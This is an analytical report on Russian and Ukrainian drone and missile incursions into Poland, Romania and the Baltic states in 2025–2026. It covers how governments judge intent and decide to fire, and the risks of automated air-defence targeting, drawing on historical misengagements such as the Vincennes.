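The number of drones is the best evidence that unrelated faults did not cause the incursion. *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), a comment from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, contrasts the 19 drones then reported with the one or two in earlier episodes. If drones strayed independently, at an average of two per large attack, the chance of 19 or more in one night would be less than one in a trillion. But wide-area jamming, or a wrong route file loaded onto a whole batch, could send many drones the same way.

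Militarnyi's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion With Extra Fuel Tanks* reports a Ukrainian analyst's finding that the wrecked Gerberas had an additional fuel tank in the nose, which would take them beyond their usual range of about 700 km. Oleśno is about 800 km from the nearest part of the Bryansk region, so at least one drone flew farther than Russia said was possible. The extra fuel does not prove that Poland was the destination, because Lviv, in western Ukraine, is also about 800 km from the city of Bryansk, and a decoy sent there would have needed the same tank.

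Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones, according to RMF24's *Koniec śledztwa ws. rosyjskich dronów. W środku były polskie karty SIM*. A SIM card lets a drone send data over a mobile network, so someone may have expected these drones to fly over Poland. Russia may instead have used whichever foreign cards it could buy, since a Polish card can also work on Ukrainian networks.

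The evidence from the routes is weaker. Analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia programmed drones along previously used violation routes* see intent in the similarity to earlier incursions, but earlier drones that strayed on the way to western Ukraine would have followed similar routes. *What Were Russian Gerbera Drones Really Looking for in Poland*, published by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, notes that the drones passed two long-range radar posts. Poland puts such radars near its eastern border, so drones from the east are bound to pass some of them.

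On the published evidence, a deliberate probe is more likely than an accident, mainly because of the number of drones and the SIM cards. An accident remains possible. If jamming cut off a group of decoys over western Ukraine before their last turn, they could have continued west until they ran out of fuel. Belarus's claim to have warned its neighbours also fits an accident, unless Minsk was covering for Moscow. Prosecutors ended their investigation without finding out who had ordered and directed the flights, and most of the file is secret. They were looking for a person to charge, so their decision does not settle whether the flights were deliberate.

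### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

In 2025, both Russian and Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states. Two Russian Gerbera drones entered Lithuania from Belarus in July, one carrying about 2 kg of explosives, and fragments of a Ukrainian drone turned up in Estonia in August. In 2026, most of the known cases involved Ukrainian drones, because Ukraine had begun attacking Ust-Luga and Primorsk, Russian oil ports close to Estonia and Finland.

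Three drones came down in the Baltic states within about 48 hours in March. One crashed in southern Lithuania after flying over Belarus. On 25 March another exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region at about 2:30 a.m., and a third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station at 3:43, without injuring anyone or affecting the station's output. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service confirmed the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. Days later two drones fell in Finland, and Kyiv apologised.

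The political damage was much greater than the physical damage. On 7 May a drone hit empty fuel tanks in Rēzekne, Latvia. Ukraine apologised again, and the dispute brought down Latvia's government within days, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The crossings continued into November, when at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that the failed attempts took place over Lithuania.

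The drones' origin is well established. Russian jamming probably diverted many of them, but this is less certain. Russia jams and spoofs satellite navigation heavily around its Baltic ports, and the drones strayed while attacking those ports. But a Latvian commander said that the Krāslava drone had either veered off course or run into electronic warfare, so an ordinary error is also possible. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and Auvere is less than 50 km from Ust-Luga. Over a 1,000 km flight, an uncorrected heading error of less than 3 degrees would take a drone 50 km off target. Investigators could distinguish the two causes if they recovered the satellite receiver's log from a wreck, because a spoofed position usually jumps or drifts in a way that a real aircraft cannot.

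Ukraine's foreign ministry and Lithuania's foreign minister say Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). In March, however, Western officials described the crashes as accidents. Russia can protect a port by feeding drones any false position that makes them miss it. Aiming a drone at a particular Latvian town would be much harder, since the spoofer would need to know its planned route and keep adjusting the false signals. Pushing drones generally westward would be easier. To tell whether Russia does this, investigators would have to compare the drones that went west with those that went east. But the eastbound drones crash inside Russia, so the Baltic governments mostly see only the westbound ones.

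Moscow has used the crashes politically, whether or not it caused them on purpose. Russian media claimed that the Baltic states had opened their airspace to Ukrainian attacks. On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service said that Ukrainian drone crews were already at Latvian bases, and warned that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. Latvia denied letting Ukraine use its territory, and Russian jamming may well have sent the drones into Latvia.

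### Would onboard autonomy keep drones on course?

Almost all of these drones flew preset routes, as long-range drones have done since the start of the war. The table lists signs that their onboard software did more than follow a route, such as navigate by camera or choose a target.

| Incident | Best-supported cause | Sign of further autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plauru, 2023 | Debris or near misses from attacks across the Danube | None |
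| Poland, September 2025 | Probably an order, possibly a shared navigation failure | None, and the SIM cards suggest a link to people |
| Puiești, November 2025 | Unclear, with damage and an order both possible | None |
| Baltic crashes, March–May 2026 | Probably jamming or spoofing | None confirmed, but two drones hit energy sites |
| Galați, May 2026 | Probably a navigation failure or overshoot | None |
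| Moldova and Romania, 8 September 2026 | Unclear | The drone type may carry camera navigation |
| Crocmaz, October–November 2026 | Probably a route that cut a corner | None |

The drone of 8 September crossed Moldova, entered Romania and crashed back in Moldova. Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone violates Moldovan and Romanian airspace, crashes in Moldova* reports that Moldova described it as a Shahed-type drone, while Defence24 identifies it as the first jet-powered Geran-4 recorded over Romania. The timing supports Defence24. Moldova detected the drone at 16:20 and tracked it leaving toward the Romanian village of Golăiești at 16:37. Golăiești is more than 100 km from Ukraine, so if radar detected the drone at the Ukrainian border, it was flying at over 350 km/h, about twice the speed of a propeller-driven Geran. Some Geran-4s carry the Susanin module, which navigates by camera. If this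 one did, either the camera failed to keep it on course or its route was intentional.

Autonomy's role is more speculative in the Baltic case, where plain navigation failure remains the better explanation. One Ukrainian drone hit a power station and another hit fuel tanks, though energy sites cover a tiny part of Estonia and Latvia. Software trained to recognise such targets might have steered a drone toward a similar one in the wrong country. But two hits could be a coincidence, and none of the published official accounts mention such software.

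Camera navigation would prevent some of these incidents, because false radio signals cannot change the stored images it relies on and each successful match with the ground removes the accumulated error. In the earlier example, a drone with a heading error of 5 degrees was 8.7 km off course after 100 km. If it corrected its position every 10 km, it would never be more than about 900 metres off. That would make a crash like the one at Auvere much less likely, but it would not protect Plauru, which is only a few hundred metres from the port.

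The camera needs recognisable terrain. Snow, cloud or darkness can hide the ground, and floods can change it. Drones that fly from Crimea toward the Danube cross about 200 km of open sea, where the camera records only waves. With the same heading error, they would reach the coast about 17 km off course, close to the Romanian border. The stored images might not cover that stretch of coast, or the software might match one bend in the river with another. A false match would give the autopilot a false position, as spoofing does.

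Target-selection software could make the remaining strays more dangerous. A Geran that misses its coordinates usually falls in a field, but a drone that searches for fuel tanks might find some in a Romanian city. Suppose 100 drones stray in a year and one in 50 hits something important, causing two serious hits. If camera navigation cut strays to 20, but target-selection software led one in five of them to something important, there would be four serious hits. An army could reduce this risk by programming drones to destroy themselves outside a set area, but this would work only if the drone could determine its location.

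Better navigation would not stop a crew from taking a shortcut through a neighbour's airspace or a commander from sending a drone across the border to test the response. It would also make it harder to believe that an incursion was an accident. Romania's president could call the drones over his country accidents partly because cheap drones were widely known to lose their way. If a camera-guided drone hit another block of flats in Galați, his government would have less reason to blame jamming and more reason to suspect that someone had ordered the strike.

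## How governments judge intent and decide whether to fire

A government that finds a foreign drone over its territory has to decide whether to shoot it down and how to treat the country that launched it. Intent matters much more for the second decision. The government can shoot without knowing the country's intent, because a drone carrying explosives is equally dangerous whether an officer sent it over the border or jamming diverted it there.

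### Inferring intent from a drone's behaviour

Officials rarely see the orders behind a flight, so they have to work backwards from what the drone did. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It starts with the odds that a flight is deliberate, before anyone looks at the details, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much likelier the drone's behaviour is on a deliberate flight than on an accidental one:

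odds after = odds before × (chance of the behaviour if deliberate ÷ chance of the behaviour if accidental)

Suppose officials think that a neighbour deliberately sends 10 per cent of the drones that cross the border, so the odds that any one crossing is deliberate are 1 to 9. A drone then circles an airbase. If deliberately sent drones are eight times as likely to do this as other drones, the odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47 per cent.

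Jamming and onboard software can make a drone's behaviour weaker evidence of intent. Suppose 1,000 drones cross the border, 100 deliberately and 900 by accident. If 80 per cent of the deliberate flights and 10 per cent of the accidental ones circle a base, officials will see 80 deliberate circles and 90 accidental ones, so the chance that any one circle is deliberate is 47 per cent. But a drone that has lost its position might circle while its camera searches for familiar terrain, or turn toward a building that resembles its target. If such behaviour becomes common and 40 per cent of the accidental flights circle a base, there will be 360 accidental circles, and the chance will fall to 80 in 440, or 18 per cent. Deliberate flights would then be only twice as likely as accidental ones to circle a base, down from eight times, although the deliberate flights have not changed.

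### How doubt can prevent overreaction or hide a test

A government that uses the lower figure may avoid retaliating for an accident. Suppose that punishing an innocent neighbour would do three times as much harm as letting a deliberate probe pass. Punishment then makes sense only if the chance of intent is above 75 per cent, so neither 47 nor 18 per cent is enough. A milder step, such as expelling a diplomat, does less harm if mistaken. If that harm were half that of ignoring a probe, the step would make sense above 33 per cent. The government would then expel a diplomat at a ratio of eight (47 per cent) but not at a ratio of two (18 per cent).

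The same doubt helps a country that really is testing its neighbour's defences. At a ratio of eight, two independent incidents raise the chance of intent from 10 to 88 per cent, past the threshold for punishment. At a ratio of two, it takes five incidents to reach 78 per cent. The country could therefore run four tests without punishment instead of one. It might run more, because incidents near the same border are seldom independent. If one jammer could explain all five, officials learn little from the fifth that they did not learn from the first.

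A careful planner can lower the ratio further by copying the routes of stray drones. At a ratio of one, the flight path gives no information about intent, so officials have to rely on wreckage, intercepted messages or spies, which usually take longer. UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* lists, among earlier incursions, a Russian Kh-55 cruise missile without a warhead that flew about 400 km into Poland in December 2022. Searchers did not find it until the following April.

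Two governments can also judge the same flight differently because they started with different estimates of the chance that it was hostile. If the observed flight path is eight times as likely for a hostile drone as for a harmless one, a government that started at 10 per cent ends at 47 per cent, while one that started at 50 per cent ends at 89 per cent. Both have calculated correctly, and more information about the flight path may not bring their estimates together soon.

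### From radar contact to permission to fire

Before forces fire at an intruder, they have to detect it, identify it, get permission and find a place where the wreckage can fall safely. Each step can fail. In May 2026, Romania's defenders lost track of a drone as it approached Galați, and it hit the city. Identification often depends on a pilot flying close enough to see the object or point a camera at it.

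Rules of engagement are the orders that set out when forces may fire and on whose authority. At a NATO press conference in September 2025, Secretary General Mark Rutte said that commanders decide whether to fire in real time, using intelligence about an aircraft's intent, its weapons and the risk it poses to forces, civilians or infrastructure. Overall authority rests with the alliance's top commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich. Days earlier, three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters had entered Estonian airspace. Allied pilots escorted them out because commanders saw no immediate threat.

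Escorting works because a MiG's pilot can see the other aircraft and turn around. A Geran drone on a preset route cannot respond to a warning, so the defenders can only shoot it down or watch where it goes. Its weapons and path therefore matter more than the intent behind it.

Polish leaders wanted a simpler rule than Rutte's. Breaking Defense's *Rutte holds back on Poland’s drone shoot down plan* quotes the prime minister, Donald Tusk, promising to shoot down objects that violate Polish territory "without discussion". The foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told the UN Security Council that Russia should not complain if Poland shot down an aircraft or missile that had entered "deliberately or by mistake". This rule removes the need to judge intent before firing, but applying it to crewed aircraft could kill a pilot who had made a navigation error. Rutte declined to say whether Poland could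 act alone or had to follow common NATO rules.

The faster an object flies, the less time a government has to judge its intent and decide whether to fire. A propeller-driven Geran at 180 km/h takes about 17 minutes to fly 50 km past the border. A jet-powered drone at 350 km/h takes less than nine minutes, and a cruise missile at 800 km/h takes less than four. In March 2024, one Russian cruise missile spent 39 seconds in Polish airspace, according to UA.News. If pilots have to ask for permission to fire after an object has crossed the border, they may get it in time for a propeller drone but probably not for a missile.

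Commanders can save time by giving permission to fire in advance. UA.News' *A Swedish Gripen was authorized to shoot down a Russian missile* describes a condition-based order, which lets a pilot decide to fire once specified conditions are met, without waiting for an answer from headquarters.

### Romania starts shooting

Romania passed a law in 2025 allowing its forces to shoot down drones, but did not use it until 24 July 2026. The military analyst Radu Tudor told the Associated Press that fear of escalation had probably held NATO back and that the injuries in Galați had changed attitudes (ABC News, *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions*, 2026).

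Radar first picked up the drone of 24 July, a Geran-2, over Ukraine near the Danube delta. Defence24 reports that Italian Eurofighters and Romanian F-16s followed it for about 80 minutes inside Romania and waited to fire until it was over empty land. A Eurofighter's missile missed, and a Romanian F-16 then destroyed the drone, which fell in a field near Padina, about halfway between the border and Bucharest.

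Waiting made the wreckage and the missile that missed less likely to hit anyone, but it also gave the drone more time to disappear or dive at something. If the fighters had a 5 per cent chance of losing it in any ten minutes, they had a 34 per cent chance of losing it at some point in 80 minutes. If a drone left alone has a 1 in 50 chance of hurting someone, and shooting it down carries a 1 in 20 chance over a town and a 1 in 1,000 chance over fields, the pilot should hold fire over the town and shoot when the drone reaches the first good stretch of fields.

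Defence24's account of Romania's six shoot-downs between July and October shows how much easier the decision is at sea.

| Date | Drones shot down | Time after entering Romanian airspace | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | One Geran-2 | About 80 minutes | Farmland near Padina |
| 26 July | Two | 11 minutes and 5 minutes | Over water |
| 16 August | One Geran-2, by Spanish F-18s | Unknown | A field 24 km inside Romania |
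| 17 October | Two jet-powered Geran-4s | Within 4 minutes | On the approach from Snake Island, in the Black Sea |

The October drones were probably the hardest targets because of their speed, yet they lasted the shortest time. The F-16s were already patrolling the border and reached the drones two minutes after they crossed it. Preparation and a clear area to fire in made up for the shorter time that jet-powered drones leave defenders to respond.

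Other drones left or crashed before anyone decided to shoot. One turned back to Ukraine on 27 July, and others crashed by themselves on 20 August and 24 September. According to Defence24's list, the defenders shot down six of at least 13 drones that entered between 24 July and the end of October.

### What fell in Poland on 20 November 2026

Russia attacked Ukraine that night with up to 100 missiles and about 400 drones, 120 of them jet-powered, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. Russia aimed most of its cruise missiles at western Ukraine. Poland raised its alert level at 1:40 and raised it again to the highest level at 5:49. Polish forces tracked 11 objects that might enter the country, partly with data from Virazh, a Ukrainian tracking system. Three crossed the border and came down near the south-eastern villages of Nowy Lipowiec and Mołodycz and the town of Rudnik nad Sanem. Nobody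 was hurt.

Polish officials changed their account of the objects more than once. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, first said they were two missiles, probably Kh-101s, and a jet-powered drone. A later account listed one missile and two jet-powered drones. By the end of November, prosecutors had concluded that all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles from a plant in Dubna, near Moscow. The authorities also first described an object that crashed near Tarnawa-Kolonia on 30 July as a ballistic missile (Shelton, 2026, *Poland says Russian ballistic missile violated airspace*), but prosecutors later identified it as a Kh-101 cruise missile.

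A Swedish pilot had to identify one of the November objects in the air before firing. Two Swedish Gripens were on patrol with two Polish F-16s. The NATO air operations centre at Uedem, Germany, which was directing the Gripens, had given them permission to fire if they could identify the target. Lieutenant General Ireneusz Nowak, Poland's operational commander, said that one pilot tried to intercept a probable Kh-101 but did not fire, because severe weather prevented the pilot from identifying it by eye or with the aircraft's cameras. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* relays Nowak's account from Rzeczpospolita.

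UA.News estimated that the missiles spent only about three minutes in Polish airspace. Investigators who had the wreckage needed days to identify the objects, so the pilot's caution seems reasonable. Still, the outcome was partly luck. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reported that early findings suggested the warhead of the missile near Nowy Lipowiec had exploded in the air and scattered debris over a large area.

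Nowak said he had no doubt about who was behind the attack, but that does not settle whether Russia meant the missiles to reach Poland. Tusk said the incident "doesn't look like an accident", and the defence minister said the date was no coincidence. Troops from 11 countries were exercising near Nowa Dęba that day to prepare for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) puts the missiles about 35 km from the drills, while other reports say nearly 100 km. The three missiles landed in different places, so the reports may refer to different ones.

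The date and place make a deliberate act more likely. How much more depends on how long the exercise lasted and how often allied troops train in that part of Poland, because a stray missile is much more likely to coincide with a month of drills than with a single day of them. As with the drones of September 2025, the number of missiles suggests that they were sent on orders, but a shared fault could also explain it, since UA.News reports that all three came from the same plant in the same quarter. The published evidence makes a deliberate act plausible but does not prove it. By 1 December Tusk himself was saying that it was "probably" intentional.

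Donald Trump told Fox News that Vladimir Putin had been landing drones in Poland and "a couple of little missiles, by mistake". The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Putin After Defending His ‘Little’ Mistakes* and Proto Thema both place the interview hours before Poland announced the impacts from the incident of 20 November, so he must have meant earlier incursions. Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026) nevertheless presented the remark as a comment on that incident. The remark shows that he already assumed Russian incursions were accidental when the new case arose. In September 2025 he had similarly called the drones in Poland a possible mistake.

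Both leaders also had motives for their public statements. Trump had just met Putin in China and told allies that Putin was ready for peace talks, while Tusk wanted the allies to provide more aircraft and radars. The statements therefore may not reflect what either government's analysts believed.

### NATO's answers in 2025 and 2026

Rutte visited Warsaw on 21 November. He called the incident dangerous and said the allies had to find out exactly what had happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Rutte promises NATO protection for Poland following Russian missile and drone incursions* (2026). Poland asked for more F-35 fighters, early-warning aircraft and simpler, faster interception procedures.

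The North Atlantic Council, where the allies' ambassadors meet, held an emergency session on 23 November. Enikos' *Στο πλευρό της Πολωνίας το NATO* (2026) carries the full statement that NATO's spokesperson made afterwards. The spokesperson held Russia fully responsible for a dangerous incident and said that Grynkewich had authorised the forward deployment of one early-warning aircraft and was considering more equipment. The spokesperson did not say whether Russia had acted intentionally and announced no change in the rules for firing.

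The council had met over similar events before. In September 2025 Poland and then Estonia called for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, which a member can do when it believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. NATO also launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more British, Danish, French and German forces to its eastern flank. On 12 August 2026 the council discussed violations in Poland and Romania, and NATO said the violations showed Russia's "increasing tolerance for risk".

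| | September 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Drones in Poland, then MiG-31s in Estonia | Violations in Poland and Romania | Three missiles in Poland |
| Russia's conduct, in NATO's words | Reckless, "intentional or not" | Dangerous and unacceptable | Dangerous |
| New military step | Eastern Sentry | No new deployment named | One early-warning aircraft, with more under study |

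On all three occasions NATO blamed Russia without ruling on intent. Rutte explained the reasoning in September 2025, when he said that an unintentional incursion would be blatant incompetence and that the allies would still have to defend themselves. This approach lets 32 governments agree on a statement even if they disagree about what Moscow wanted. A country also gains less from disguising a deliberate test as an accident if it has to answer for accidents too. However, that effect depends on serious consequences, and a statement and one surveillance aircraft do Russia little harm.

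At a meeting of foreign ministers on 2 December, Poland asked the allies to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones before they reached NATO territory. Sikorski had argued that doing so over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would count as self-defence, though he was still cautious about possible damage from falling debris. The Korea Times' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026) reports that Canada and France took the proposal seriously and Finland was open to examining it. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned that the danger of the war spreading had grown. Rutte had already said that the allies had no consensus on such shoot-downs.

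### Does restraint invite more incursions?

Supporters of restraint can point to a missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022. Investigators found that it had come from Ukrainian air defences responding to a Russian attack, so retaliating against Russia that night would have punished the wrong country. Volodymyr Dubovik, a Ukrainian scholar of international relations, told UA.News that NATO's response in November 2026 was measured but not too restrained. He expected the allies to conclude that Russia had probably not meant to attack Poland.

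Others think Russia learns from restraint that it can go further. NATO's former secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen warned in 2025 that if the allies did not stop Moscow's tests, "one day they won’t be tests". In Associated Press' *Poland urges NATO to consider destroying Russian missiles and drones* (2026), Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, says that without firm red lines "we will have the next level". The move from drones in 2025 to missiles in 2026 seems to support this view, but Russian cruise missiles also entered Poland in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so the trend is less clear than the last two years suggest. Heavier Russian attacks on western Ukraine would also send more missiles astray, even if Moscow had not changed its policy.

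Romania allows a rough comparison because it switched from watching drones to shooting at them within a few days. At least 19 drones entered the country between January and late July 2026, or about 2.7 a month. Defence24 lists at least nine from August to October, or three a month. The lack of a visible drop after the switch counts against the claim that restraint had been inviting the flights, though the numbers are small and the two counts may use different methods. No response would have deterred the drones if most of them strayed by accident, and if some were tests, whoever sent them may have been willing to lose a cheap drone to learn how quickly the F-16s arrived.

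The July shoot-downs did not cause the escalation that Romania had feared. Romania expelled a Russian diplomat afterward and showed Moscow's ambassador pieces of a drone. The Russian embassy denied ever directing combat drones at Romania and promised a response to the expulsion, but it did not threaten to retaliate for the lost drones. Retaliation would have been hard to justify after that denial, and doubt about intent allowed Russia to accept the losses quietly.

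This makes a good case for shooting down uncrewed intruders over a country's own sea or empty land, where the defender clearly has the right to fire and no Russian crew is at risk, but a weaker case for firing over Ukraine. Polish forces tracked 11 objects on 20 November, eight of which never entered Poland. If NATO had fired at all 11 before they reached the border, most of its targets would have been weapons on their way to Ukrainian cities, and Moscow could have argued that the alliance had joined the war.

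## Automated air defences and shooting at the wrong target

Ukrainian crews have far more to identify than the Swedish pilot who held fire over Poland in November 2026, who had one missile to deal with. Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*, counts more than 8,000 Russian drones and decoys in May 2026, which is about 260 a day and twice as many as a year earlier. Nobody can follow each of them for 80 minutes, as NATO fighters did with the Geran that fell near Padina. Defenders have handed some of the work to software because of the lack of time, the number of targets and the price of missiles.

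### Time, numbers and money

A drone that radar detects 15 km from a power station reaches it in 300 seconds at 180 km/h, or in 120 seconds if it has a jet engine and flies at 450 km/h. The crew defending the station has less time than that to decide whether to launch an interceptor, a small drone that destroys other drones by ramming them or exploding beside them. If the interceptor takes off from the station at 300 km/h and the crew wants to hit the intruder at least 3 km away, the interceptor needs 36 seconds to cover that distance. The slower drone comes within 3 km after 240 seconds, so the crew has 204 seconds before it must launch. The jet-powered drone comes within 3 km after 96 seconds, which leaves the crew 60 seconds.

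Suppose the crew takes 15 seconds to confirm that the radar has found a real object, 60 seconds to work out what it is, 30 seconds to get permission and 15 seconds to launch. The total of 120 seconds leaves plenty of time against the slow drone but is a minute too long against the fast one. Software that classified the object in 5 seconds would cut the total to 65 seconds, which is still slightly too long. The crew would also have to get permission faster or in advance.

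Earlier warning would solve the same problem without reducing the crew's role. At 450 km/h, each extra kilometre of warning gives the crew 8 more seconds, so detecting the drone at 22.5 km would leave time for the whole human procedure. Partly for this reason, Ukraine has spread thousands of microphones across the country to listen for drone engines. Radar alone often can't give enough warning, because low-flying drones stay below its horizon. Over flat ground, a radar 5 metres up cannot detect a drone flying at 20 metres from farther than about 28 km, and hills reduce that distance.

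Operators' attention also limits defence against mass attacks. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* explains that a skilled pilot has to steer an interceptor by hand in three dimensions, often at night, which restricts how many interceptions one person can make. If each takes five minutes, a pilot can try six in half an hour. Software that flies the last stretch might let the same person run three interceptors at once and try 18. The operator would then have 100 seconds for each target instead of 300, so some of the extra interceptions would come from spending less time checking targets.

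A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million and a Shahed drone as little as $35,000, according to Air Force Times (2026), a ratio of about 85 to one. Interceptors are also in short supply. Patriot's main manufacturer delivered about 600 of its newest interceptors in 2025, fewer than the number of drones and decoys Russia launched in an average three days in May 2026.

An interceptor drone can cost as little as $2,000. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council says the country made 100,000 interceptors in a year and that their success rate is above 60 per cent. At that price and a 60 per cent success rate, destroying one Shahed would take about $3,300 worth of interceptors, roughly a tenth of the Shahed's price. The council doesn't say what it counts as a success, but even at a rate of 10 per cent, the interceptors used to destroy a Shahed would cost less than the Shahed.

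Cheap interceptors probably make crews quicker to fire, because a commander with 500 interceptor drones has less reason to confirm what the target is than one with eight Patriot missiles.

### How much of an interception is automatic

Interceptor drones brought down about 30 per cent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed in February 2026, according to its air force (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Over Kyiv, they brought down more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds destroyed. People steered nearly all of these interceptors. In June, JL (2026) reposted a New York Times report that counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. If Ukraine destroyed 6,000 drones and decoys in May, and interceptors accounted for the same share as in February, they brought down about 1,800 in that month alone.

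Detection has been largely automatic for decades. Computers join successive radar returns into a track, the path of what appears to be one object. Classification is becoming automatic too. In United24 Media's *Jet-Powered Geran-5 and Shaheds Mark a New Phase of Russia’s Air Terror*, Timofiy Yurkov, co-founder of a Ukrainian maker of jamming equipment, says that modern systems recognise a drone model from its radio signals within milliseconds and then jam the frequencies it uses. They cannot recognise a drone this way if it transmits nothing, so crews also need radar, microphones and cameras.

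Interceptors differ most in how they approach the target. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration of the P1-SUN, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. The pilot flew it toward a dummy Shahed until the shape was clear on the screen, switched on automatic targeting, let go of the sticks and finally pressed the button for the strike. The P1-SUN uses the same kind of terminal guidance as an FPV drone, but against a target in the air.

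A newer interceptor automates 95 per cent of the cycle from launch to impact, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors*. An operator watches the tracks, picks one and orders the attack. The interceptor flies out, identifies the drone with its own sensors and attacks it. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that the minister announced the interceptor's first combat success, against a Shahed in the Kharkiv region.

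The 95 per cent figure is a poor measure of control, because the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target. The interceptor is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the operator picks a dot on a map and the software matches that dot to an object in the sky. If a Ukrainian drone is passing close to the Shahed, the interceptor could select the Ukrainian drone instead. Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, helps units keep track of friendly drones, but this depends on every unit reporting its flights.

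Guns leave a person even less time to decide whether to fire. A heavy machine gun can hit a drone out to perhaps 1.5 km, which a propeller-driven Geran covers in 30 seconds and a jet-powered one in 12. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret made public in 2025 at about $150,000 each, searches, tracks and aims by itself. Its developers said it needed almost no human involvement, but they have not published the settings that determine how its crews authorise fire.

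NATO's eastern members have bought or borrowed similar equipment. Germany gave Slovakia two Mantis batteries, 35 mm guns it had built to protect its bases in Afghanistan from rockets and mortar shells. Poland and Romania received Merops, an American interceptor-drone system, in late 2025. Its interceptors can use onboard software to reach a target when jamming cuts their links.

These short-range weapons are safer for airliners in one respect, because a machine gun can't reach an aircraft at cruising height and an interceptor drone flying at 300 km/h can't catch one. Most interceptor drones also have a camera, so an operator with a working link gets a last look before impact, whereas missile crews often fire at something they have never seen. But interceptors are getting faster as Russia switches to jet-powered drones. *Ukrainian companies developing jet-powered interceptor UAVs* (Rozouvan,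 Janes, 2026) reports that one jet-powered interceptor has already brought down a Geran.

### Most tracks are harmless

An automated air defence that rarely misidentifies aircraft can still fire half its shots at the wrong target if most of the aircraft it tracks are harmless. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and mistakes 1 per cent of harmless ones for hostile. If it tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile, it will fire on average at 9.9 hostile aircraft and 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones. The drone that searched for tanks in an earlier example had the same problem.

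The share of wrong shots depends heavily on how many attackers are in the sky.

| Hostile tracks among 1,000 | Right engagements | Wrong engagements | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | About 1 | About 10 | 91% |

Ukraine on a night of heavy attacks resembles the first row. It closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so most large objects that approach a city from the east are hostile. A country in a crisis short of war resembles the last row, because airliners, private aeroplanes and its own air force are still flying. If an army bought a system with an excellent record in Ukraine and used it during such a crisis, it would get a much worse ratio from the same software.

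A second check helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a camera also mistakes 1 per cent of harmless objects for threats, independently of the radar, the 9.9 wrong engagements fall to about 0.1. But the checks often share a weakness. The same fog can obscure the camera's view and make a pilot fly low, which looks suspicious on radar. If the camera repeated half of the radar's mistakes, about five wrong engagements would remain.

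Defenders can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they fire, but they then miss more attackers. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Neither radar nor other defences had detected it, and no alarm sounded. The US Army's report said that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties (summarised in Inquisitr, *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6*, 2026). After a miss like that, crews are likely to fire on weaker evidence. In 1987 the US frigate *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 of the ship's sailors. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew this when they saw an unidentified aircraft in the same waters 14 months later.

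### What crews and machines got wrong

Several official inquiries have examined the loss of aircraft to misengagements, in which forces fire on something that is not a legitimate or intended target. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's reports with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The team found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code from its transponder, a radio that answers radar signals. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending toward them and gaining speed.

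One sailor had also reported a military code. He had kept his equipment set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, so the code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there. The captain had less than four minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. Fogarty concluded that crew members under stress had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the same aircraft harmless. The design of Aegis contributed to the error. Its large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

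On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were defending themselves and had about a minute to respond. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no proper link to its headquarters. The British board of inquiry found that the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

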